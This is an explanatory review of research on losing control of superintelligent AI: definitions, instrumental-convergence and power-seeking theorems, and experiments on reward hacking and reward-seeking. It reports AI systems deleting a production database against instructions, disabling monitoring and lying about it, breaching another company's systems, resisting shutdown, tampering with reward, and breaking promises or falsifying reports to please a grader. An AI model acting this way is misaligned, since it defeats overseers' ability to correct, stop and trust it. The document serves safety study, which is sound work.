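# Losing Control of Superintelligent AI: Resource Acquisition, Critical Infrastructure and Human Welfare

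## What does it mean to lose control of a superintelligent system?

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. The most serious concern involves superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership. The concern is roughly that such a system would pursue aims its developers did not intend, gather money, computers and influence, come to control or manipulate the infrastructure people depend on, and leave them badly off.

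No developer has publicly shown a superintelligent system. As of December 2026, the strongest models outperform most specialists in parts of mathematics and programming. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, also report that models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical skills that could be misused. But a superintelligent system would have to outperform people in "virtually all domains", and a present model can do expert work in one field yet fail at something most people find easy. Claims about superintelligence are therefore inferences from theory or from the behaviour of weaker systems.

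The worry that people could lose control of machines is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler published a letter in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that described machines as a kind of mechanical life that was evolving and might one day replace humans as the dominant species. He worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a society that had destroyed most of its machines. It is unclear how seriously Butler meant it, but the mathematician Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture, where he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. The statistician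 I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, extended the discussion to superintelligence in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so the first one would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### The parts of oversight

People control an AI system through oversight, which is their ability to see what it is doing and to correct, restrict or stop it. To see what it is doing, they need records of what it ran, what it paid for and whom it wrote to. Even if everyone can read a log of ten thousand actions, nobody may be able to work out from it what the system is trying to achieve. To correct the system, people change its instructions, training or permissions, and the change has to stay in effect. To stop it, they have to halt every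 copy.

Each of these can fail while the others work. An operator may have a working off switch but see no reason to use it because the logs look normal. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop, an idea borrowed from safety engineering. Sensors measure a process, a controller compares the measurements with its own model of that process, and actuators carry out the controller's commands. A fault or delay anywhere in the loop can break it.

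*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds three other ways to lose control: people may be unable to set or reset the system's goals, the goals may be the wrong ones, or the controller may have "insufficient variety", a cybernetics term meaning that it has fewer responses than there are situations it must handle. Insufficient variety probably matters most for superintelligence, because people could keep access to every log and switch and still have no response to an action nobody had anticipated.

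According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, leading AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

Control differs from alignment. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. They argue that such alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, because good safeguards might contain a misaligned system, meaning one that tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. One of the main disputes is how well safeguards could contain a system much more intelligent than its overseers.

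### Where the definitions differ

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines control as lost only if regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The 2025 edition had used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this phrase left open whether control counts as lost when an extremely costly recovery eventually succeeds. The 2026 wording does count such cases as loss of control.

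The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control more broadly. It covers any risk that arises because people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, whether or not they could later regain control. The Code treats difficulty of reversal only as a contributing feature of a systemic risk. The essential features are that the risk arises from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

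Some incidents that have already happened would count as loss of control if "reliably direct" were read literally. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that deleted a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They doubt that the drafters of the Code had such cases in mind, since a deleted database hardly affects the EU market.

Their own proposal, made at Apollo Research, replaces the single line with three grades. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost.

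- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, which people contain easily. The upper limit is a loss of about $1.4 billion, a threshold taken from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the standard example.

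Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded grade and four in the strict grade. None was only a deviation, which is partly why Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control.

An example shows why the choice of definition matters. Suppose a company gives a data-analysis job to an AI agent, a model set up to plan and act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. To finish sooner, the agent rents servers without authorisation.

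| What happens next | Bengio and colleagues | Code of Practice | Stix and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer sees the bill next morning and shuts everything down | Not loss of control | Arguable: direction failed, shutdown worked, and the market felt nothing | Deviation |
| The agent has put copies of itself on machines around the world; removing them takes months and costs $50 billion | Loss of control | Loss of control | Bounded |
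| Nobody can remove the copies, and what they do ends in human extinction | Loss of control | Loss of control | Strict |
| Nobody can remove the copies, but so far they do little damage | Loss of control | Fits the wording, though the market impact is small | No clear grade |

The last row is awkward because Stix and colleagues describe two dimensions, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but used the same cost estimate for both. A system that has done little damage so far but is impossible to remove therefore has no natural place on their chart. A chart for superintelligence should include that case, because the damage may come long after the last chance to prevent it. For the same reason, the stricter definition, which centres on recovery, seems better for this threat, and the looser ones are better suited to regulating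 products already on sale.

The first row is still worth recording as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, treats unauthorised acquisition of resources as an indicator of loss-of-control risk, and Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

### Active or passive, sudden or gradual

Loss of control is active when the system undermines human control, and passive when people stop exercising that control, usually because they rely on the system. The rented servers could be an example of either. If the agent relabels the invoices to keep the accounts department from noticing them, the loss is active. If the company has automated invoice approval and nobody reads the invoices anymore, the loss is passive, and the agent need not have hidden anything. Uuk and colleagues attribute passive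 loss to competitive pressure and trust in the systems' decisions, which lead people to delegate more and more until the decisions are too complex or opaque to follow and intervention is no longer practical.

Losses of control also differ in speed. Barrett and colleagues contrast a "decisive" loss, an overt and quick takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which threats and weaknesses build up until some event tips the balance. An active loss can be slow too, since a system could spend years quietly collecting accounts and allies. A slow, passive loss across a whole society is called gradual disempowerment. When control is lost slowly, nobody may be able to say exactly when it happened.

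Research has focused mostly on active scenarios. Bengio and colleagues limit their main discussion to these, as do Uuk and colleagues, who narrow theirs further to systems that seek power. Most of the experimental evidence is therefore about systems that resist people, and it has little bearing on how likely people are to give up control.

### Three conditions

For active loss of control to happen, Bengio and colleagues argue, three things have to be present together.

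People can lose control of a system only if it is capable enough. Proposed capabilities include planning and acting autonomously, deceiving and persuading people, inferring what people believe, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitoring, and making working copies of itself. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough, or at what level.

For control to be lost, a system must also have a harmful propensity. Propensity is how readily a system does something it is able to do, so a system that could disable its monitors but has no tendency to do so poses no danger in this respect. Someone might instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or because they believe it should be free, but the more common concern is unintended misalignment. This concern draws on the thesis of instrumental convergence, according to which agents with very different final goals tend to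 share certain intermediate ones, such as survival and acquiring resources.

The third condition is an enabling environment, and Bengio and colleagues identify three features of it. Criticality is the importance of whatever the system is connected to, which is high for an energy grid or a payment network and low for a batch of rented servers. Access covers the channels through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a cloud account. Permissions are what it is authorized to do, such as run code or spend money. If the data-analysis agent had no authority to spend, it could get its servers only by theft or persuasion. If the same agent controlled a regional power grid, the same disregard for instructions might cause a blackout.

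The environment is the only one of the three conditions that people can change today. Stix and colleagues recommend starting there because nobody has settled which capabilities and propensities matter or how to measure them. They advise giving a system only the access and permissions that its task requires. This is sensible for present systems but less reliable for superintelligence, because the conditions are not independent, and a capable enough system can expand its own access and permissions. Bengio and colleagues include in their third condition any access that a system "can gain", and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting further permissions.

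### The judgement of February 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They gave three reasons. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but on longer ones they lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models had disabled simulated monitoring and made false statements about it afterwards, but only in laboratory settings. Models also could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a server.

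That judgement reflects what agents could do when it was made. By the same researchers' figures, the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and agents can now complete tasks well over half an hour long. Reviews of the evidence also become outdated. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible" based on 19 studies, but those studies covered systems available up to mid-2025. The rating also describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

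In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published its assessment of the incident that September. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel and also chaired the February report, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory". People halted the incident, so it was not a loss of control by the February definition. All three conditions can evidently be present to some degree without causing a loss of control, and nobody yet knows how much of each it would take. The Panel questioned whether safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand and plan around them, though it did not predict a severe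 loss of control.

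## Why would a system with almost any goal seek resources and resist being stopped?

The main theoretical reason to expect a superintelligent system to seek power is that a few things help with almost any goal. A system needs computers whether it is designing drugs or trading shares, and it can do neither once someone has switched it off. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a system with a harmless goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers took care to prevent it. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it, not an urge or feeling. Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence in a 2012 paper and again in *Superintelligence*.

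### The argument step by step

Bostrom never set the argument out formally, but it needs something like these five premises.

1. The system chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal.
2. Intelligence does not determine the goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. Certain things would make a system more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
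4. Intelligent systems are therefore likely to pursue those things.
5. They will pursue them so far that people permanently lose power over their own future.

For the third premise, Bostrom lists five goals: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It will calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody rewrites it to do something else, if it reasons better, if it designs faster machines and if it has more energy to run them. The same is true of a system whose goal is to cure a disease. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares instrumental goals like these to petrol stations, where nearly every driver has to stop wherever they are going.

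Resistance to shutdown follows in the same way, without any fear of death. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and took over the Earth's resources to build more computers. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without taking over those resources. That system was far from superintelligent, but it shows that a hard goal need not require unlimited resources.

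The third premise is the least disputed, although Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that it depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. Most critics attack the fourth and fifth. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow remarks that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take time that he values more. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on its usefulness, the odds of success and what the pursuit would require giving up. Several researchers have tried to show mathematically that systems would pursue what is useful to them.

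### Taking resources from a region the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early model of the argument that divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent takes an action in every region, and its resources determine which actions are available. It assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the feasible plan with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to any region that has the same value whatever happens there.

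A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that gives back whatever resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later generate more than that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. This is because a plan that takes nothing from the region gives up the better result and gains nothing the agent values in return. They also prove that an agent that cares about the region, but only up to a limit, still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit.

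"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a toy world, the Bit Universe, to show why an agent would take resources from regions it doesn't care about. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently scrambles the bit, or spend a unit to flip a bit. Suppose it wants as many ones as possible in its home region, which reads 0000, and is indifferent to a neighbouring region that reads 1010. Using only the home region, it can burn two zeros to flip the other two, and end up with two ones. If it burns the neighbour's four bits instead, it can flip all four of its own and end up with four ones.

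An agent that has some concern for its neighbour can still destroy the pattern in the neighbour's region. If it values ones in both regions, it will turn almost every zero in both into a one or burn it, whatever arrangement the inhabitants preferred.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts the theorems but finds them unsurprising. He writes that an agent that cares nothing for people will not treat them well, just as he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The model also takes the weight on each region as given, so designers could weight the human region heavily, and resources would then flow towards it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's best answer is their example of an agent that values ones everywhere. A large weight protects people only if the agent values the same things about their region as they do, and Benson-Tilsen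 and Soares expect human preferences to be too complicated for that to happen by default. This is plausible, but it is an assumption that the theorems do not prove.

The model is also awkward for studying shutdown because the agent is not part of the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent the agent's death only by adding a special rule that takes away its actions.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

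*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) deals with shutdown directly. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions move the world between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is near 0, only the next state matters, and the agent becomes very patient as γ approaches 1.

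They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their measure of it in capitals. For a state s, take each reward function R that the agent might have, find the largest total reward V that it could collect starting from s, and average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state with no exit has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, its current state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

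POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all rewarded shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. To make a claim about most goals, Turner and colleagues therefore use symmetry. A reward function's orbit is the set of all versions made by shuffling which state gets which number. If the outcomes of one action include a copy of the outcomes of another, plus some more, then for every reward function that favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours the larger set. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit, in which the smaller set never gets more votes than the larger.

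Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave, while staying on usually lets it settle in any of several other states. So for most reward functions in an orbit, a perfectly patient optimal agent avoids shutdown.

The action that leads to more POWER is not always the best one. An appendix describes a small environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Turner and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

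Real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with the weaker condition that people or training can retarget the system by changing a parameter, such as its goal. Roughly, for every setting that makes the system choose shutdown, several rearranged versions of that setting must make it choose something else. This condition covers agents that settle for a good enough plan, agents that sample a few plans at random and take the best, and agents that minimise their utility. The result does not apply to a program that switches itself off at midnight whatever its settings, because that program is not retargetable.

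### One shutdown and three alternatives

Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down or stay on and bring about A, B or C. The reward for each of these four outcomes is drawn independently and at random between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a three-in-four chance that staying on is best.

The same count works without randomness. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to shutdown and its three alternatives. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other three-quarters. With n alternatives the share is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for orbits, which are sets of reward functions made by rearranging the same rewards among outcomes. In a similar small environment, at least three-quarters of every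 orbit favours avoiding shutdown. They also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The result comes entirely from the number of outcomes. An agent that wanted the lowest reward would also avoid shutdown in three cases out of four, and so would one that picked its outcome by rolling a four-sided die. This is why the 2022 theorem covers so many kinds of agent, and it is also a reason not to read the theorem as showing that agents have a survival instinct.

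Suppose training favours deferring to people by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for shutting down on request, while the other rewards are still drawn at random.

| Bonus for shutting down | Staying on is best, with 3 alternatives | Staying on is best, with 1,000 alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

With three alternatives, a bonus of 0.25 makes staying on the best choice in half of cases. With a thousand, the best alternative almost certainly has a reward close to 1, and staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four despite the same bonus. A more capable system will probably see more alternatives, so a preference for deferring that is large enough in a weak system might be too small in a more capable one.

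The result changes if deference takes priority over everything else the system values. Let p be the probability that training achieves this, and suppose the rewards are random when it fails. With three alternatives, staying on is then best in 0.75 × (1 − p) of cases, or 7.5% if p is 0.9. With a thousand alternatives and the same p, the figure is about 10%, so the number of alternatives hardly matters.

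These figures are consistent with the symmetry theorem. The bonus of 0.5 could sit on any of the four outcomes, and those four versions make up the orbit. Staying on is best in 27% of cases when the bonus is on shutdown and in 91% when it is on A, B or C, for an average of 75% across the four versions. The theorem weights the versions equally, but a developer trying to build a deferential system is aiming for the one with the bonus on shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

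### Would random goals lead to power-seeking?

Gallow grants Bostrom, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence would have desires, and that without careful design these would be like a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow's model represents desires as numbers, one for each complete way the world could go, including what the agent itself does. These ways all have the same expected number, and learning one number gives no information about the others.

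Given any two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it is generally no more likely to acquire resources than to leave them. But Gallow finds that the agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance (if the numbers follow a bell curve), choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more options later.

The worked example illustrates the last bias. The agent is equally likely to prefer shutdown or A when those are the only two options, and the same is true for B and for C. Staying on is the more likely choice only because the agent can then pick the best of the three.

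Gallow denies that a bias toward options that allow more later choices amounts to self-preservation. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers it the same choice again. Roulette makes more later choices possible, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Getting rid of people might also leave the agent with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. Even a real bias can leave the favored outcome unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

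The best reply to Gallow is that real goals are unlikely to be random in his sense. His agent is as likely to dislike owning computers as to like it, and these cases cancel out. But developers mostly train systems to produce results, such as a working program or a profitable trade. Computers are useful for goals of that kind, and a system with such a goal would rarely dislike owning them. However, this reply depends on which goals training produces, so it doesn't show that almost any goal would lead a system to seek resources. Gallow concludes that the question needs empirical work.

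He considers goal preservation the most plausible entry on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and choose between two prizes later, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Keeping its desires lets it have whichever prize it now prefers. If the three possible outcomes have random values, keeping its desires is best in two cases out of three.

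*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue any goal it has. That seems correct about what counts as irrational, but it is less reassuring about whether agents will accept changes to their goals. An agent decides whether to accept a change while it still has the old goal, and the change usually looks bad by that goal's standard.

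### How much power would a system want?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses on the last premise. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a forecast of catastrophe, the argument has to show that systems would want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying every competitor.

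Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem does not fill this gap. At most, it shows that a system with dangerous aims would resist being switched off, which leaves open whether it would have such aims. A system that seeks POWER in their technical sense is only putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which could include helping people.

He also uses their counting method to argue against them. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make a system safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because one sheep-counting state is much like another, then the number of states alone is a poor guide to what an agent would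 do. A defender could answer that we should count only outcomes that differ in ways that might plausibly matter for a goal, and that a running system can reach many more of those. But I find no such rule in the theorem, and without one the proportion of reward functions that favour staying on depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

Thorstad also objects to treating every way of shuffling an agent's rewards as equally likely. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but his upbringing was never equally likely to produce that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of bad rearrangements without making him more dangerous. The same may be true of a system that can learn what people value. A defender can accept that some rearrangements are less likely than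 others, and claim only that training sometimes gives a system the wrong goals and that most of the possible wrong goals favour staying on.

The central question is how far training would have to miss its target. Thorstad says a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed that concern. He doubts that language models are heading that way. When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do with real tools and a strong incentive, which is a question for behavioural experiments.

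### Turner's own reservations

Turner has become a critic of his own early work. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents". But he had already said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about the properties people want from a transformative AI system. He later wrote that the optimal-policy paper makes a serious mistake by treating reward as what a trained agent tries to get, and he added disclaimers to the paper.

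In reinforcement learning, the training process uses reward to adjust the system, making behaviour that earns reward more likely. The resulting system need not represent reward or aim at it, just as someone who learned to cook because their parents praised them may go on cooking with no thought of praise. A theorem about policies that maximise reward therefore does not necessarily apply to the systems that training produces.

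Turner has a higher opinion of the 2022 paper because it does not require optimal behaviour and has some chance of applying to realistic training. He still regards its results as informative about systems that choose actions based on the outcomes they expect. His reservation limits the argument to such systems, but training may still produce them, since planning towards outcomes is useful for many tasks.

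### Bounded, short-term and rule-bound goals

Some goals give a system little reason to gather resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the goal of using as few resources as possible. Gallow gives a more ordinary example, a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop new technology or hoard resources would delay the delivery.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the standard reply that a limited goal does not guarantee limited effort. A system that has made exactly one million paperclips can never be certain it counted correctly, so if it has no other goal, it has a reason to keep building better instruments to check. The milk example avoids this because delay counts against the system. A bounded goal is therefore safer if effort and side effects also count against the system, so that it stops checking when the benefit no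 longer outweighs them.

An older proposal is to build agents that accept any plan that scores above a certain threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that one way to pass the threshold is to build a powerful second agent that does look for the best plan. The first agent could accept this plan, although it would not have to choose it over a modest one.

Short-term goals weaken the incentive to stay on. Suppose that, in the worked example, staying on first takes the agent to an intermediate state with its own random reward, and that it can settle in A, B or C only after that. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that staying on is best is 1/2 + γ/4. A perfectly patient agent stays on in 75% of cases, one with γ at 0.5 in 62.5%, and one that looks only at the next state in 50%. Complete impatience therefore removes the bias towards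 staying on but does not create a preference for shutting down. Impatient agents would also be harder to sell, because customers want agents that can finish long projects.

Rules work differently because they exclude some actions no matter how useful they are. Thorstad suggests that a system could estimate the probability that people would judge an action morally non-catastrophic, and ignore any action whose probability falls below some threshold. If the rule holds, adding more alternatives does not weaken it, as with the deference that took priority in the worked example. But a rule may not cover every relevant action, so a system that must never resist shutdown might still start a copy elsewhere or persuade someone not to press the button. The system's estimate of what people would accept could also be wrong, especially for actions nobody has seen before.

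Russell and his collaborators have proposed that a system should be uncertain about what people want and treat people's decisions as evidence of it. Suppose an assistant has a plan that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its user, and the user knows which. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average, but letting the user veto the plan is worth 5, so the assistant has a reason to leave the off switch working.

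The incentive to defer shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. If the user also vetoes good plans by mistake 2% of the time, deferring is worth only about 9.7, so by its own estimate the assistant does better by going ahead. This approach is therefore most reliable while the system knows it has a lot to learn from people. That may not be true of a superintelligence, or of a system that wrongly believes it has nothing left to learn.

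### What the theorems establish about trained systems

The formal results show that a system can resist shutdown without malice, fear or an explicit instruction to do so. An ordinary goal can be enough if the system plans ahead, staying on serves the goal better than shutting down, and nothing in the goal favours deferring to people who want to stop it. The results also show that this does not depend on perfect optimisation. But Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and the later theorem applies only if training can be retargeted in the required way.

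Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár modelled actual training more closely in a 2023 paper. They assume that a system learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Training does not determine the rewards in that situation, so many goals remain possible, and under their simplifying assumptions most of them favour avoiding shutdown. The result would be less worrying if the system's training had included many shutdown requests and what it learned from them carried over to new situations.

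The three-in-four figure is therefore not an estimate for any real model. Turning it into one would require knowing how often training produces a system that pursues outcomes through long plans, how strongly that system defers to people, and whether it still defers when it has much more to gain by staying on.

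## Does training produce systems that behave this way?

Developers shape a modern AI system's goals indirectly, through training that reinforces whatever a grader scores highly. The grader may be a person, another AI model or a program that runs tests on code. A model can score well throughout training and still learn something its developers did not intend.

### How a model can end up with aims nobody chose

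Sometimes the training score leaves out part of what people care about. *TAP* (2026), a study of training agents for real-world tasks, examined requests that an agent can usually carry out immediately without harm, but where doing so causes damage in about 10% of episodes. Suppose that acting immediately earns 1 point when it is harmless and 0 when it is harmful, while checking first always earns 0.8 because it takes extra steps. Acting immediately then averages 0.9, so training favours it, even though all the harm occurs when the agent doesn't check. In the experiments, agents sometimes checked first before they were trained, but did so less often as training went on.

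A model can also score well in training while learning the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes the standard example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Running right earned the same score in training as seeking the coin, so the difference showed only when researchers moved the coin.

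In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove what the agents pursued. This suggests that misgeneralisation follows patterns that developers might learn to predict, at least in small agents.

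The third route is reward hacking, or scoring well on a training or test measure in a way that defeats its purpose. A coding model that has to make a program pass its tests may write the expected answers into the program instead of fixing it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely do this, train on the test data and play down problems in the finished work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in four games with built-in loopholes, one of which let a model tamper with its own reward. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

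Newer models do not necessarily cheat less. The evaluation organisation METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same test setup, as Højmark and colleagues report. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of rule-breaking in 44 model versions, made no advance prediction about whether cheating would rise or fall over time. Developers train against reward hacking, but more capable models may find shortcuts more easily.

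### Testing for reward-seeking

A model that cheats on tests may have learned only a few narrow tricks. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a broader tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their work bears directly on Turner's objection that a trained system need not aim at reward.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader and developers agree. To create a disagreement, the researchers generated thousands of false memos, news articles, papers and other documents, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones; the other version reversed these preferences.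 If each copy uses the quotation marks that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised such a prompt as a test.

The researchers first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or the company's leadership. It mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

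They then applied it to four snapshots from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the training had apparently not just made it more responsive to authority in general.

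Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its coding task only by using it. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. The early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Changing the documents therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by nearly 70 late in training. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

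Despite the 87% figure, the documents did not teach the late snapshot to lie, since it broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of them. Believing that honesty would score well did change its behaviour. It is encouraging that the behaviour was easy to change, but this also means that good behaviour might disappear when the model concludes that nobody is grading it.

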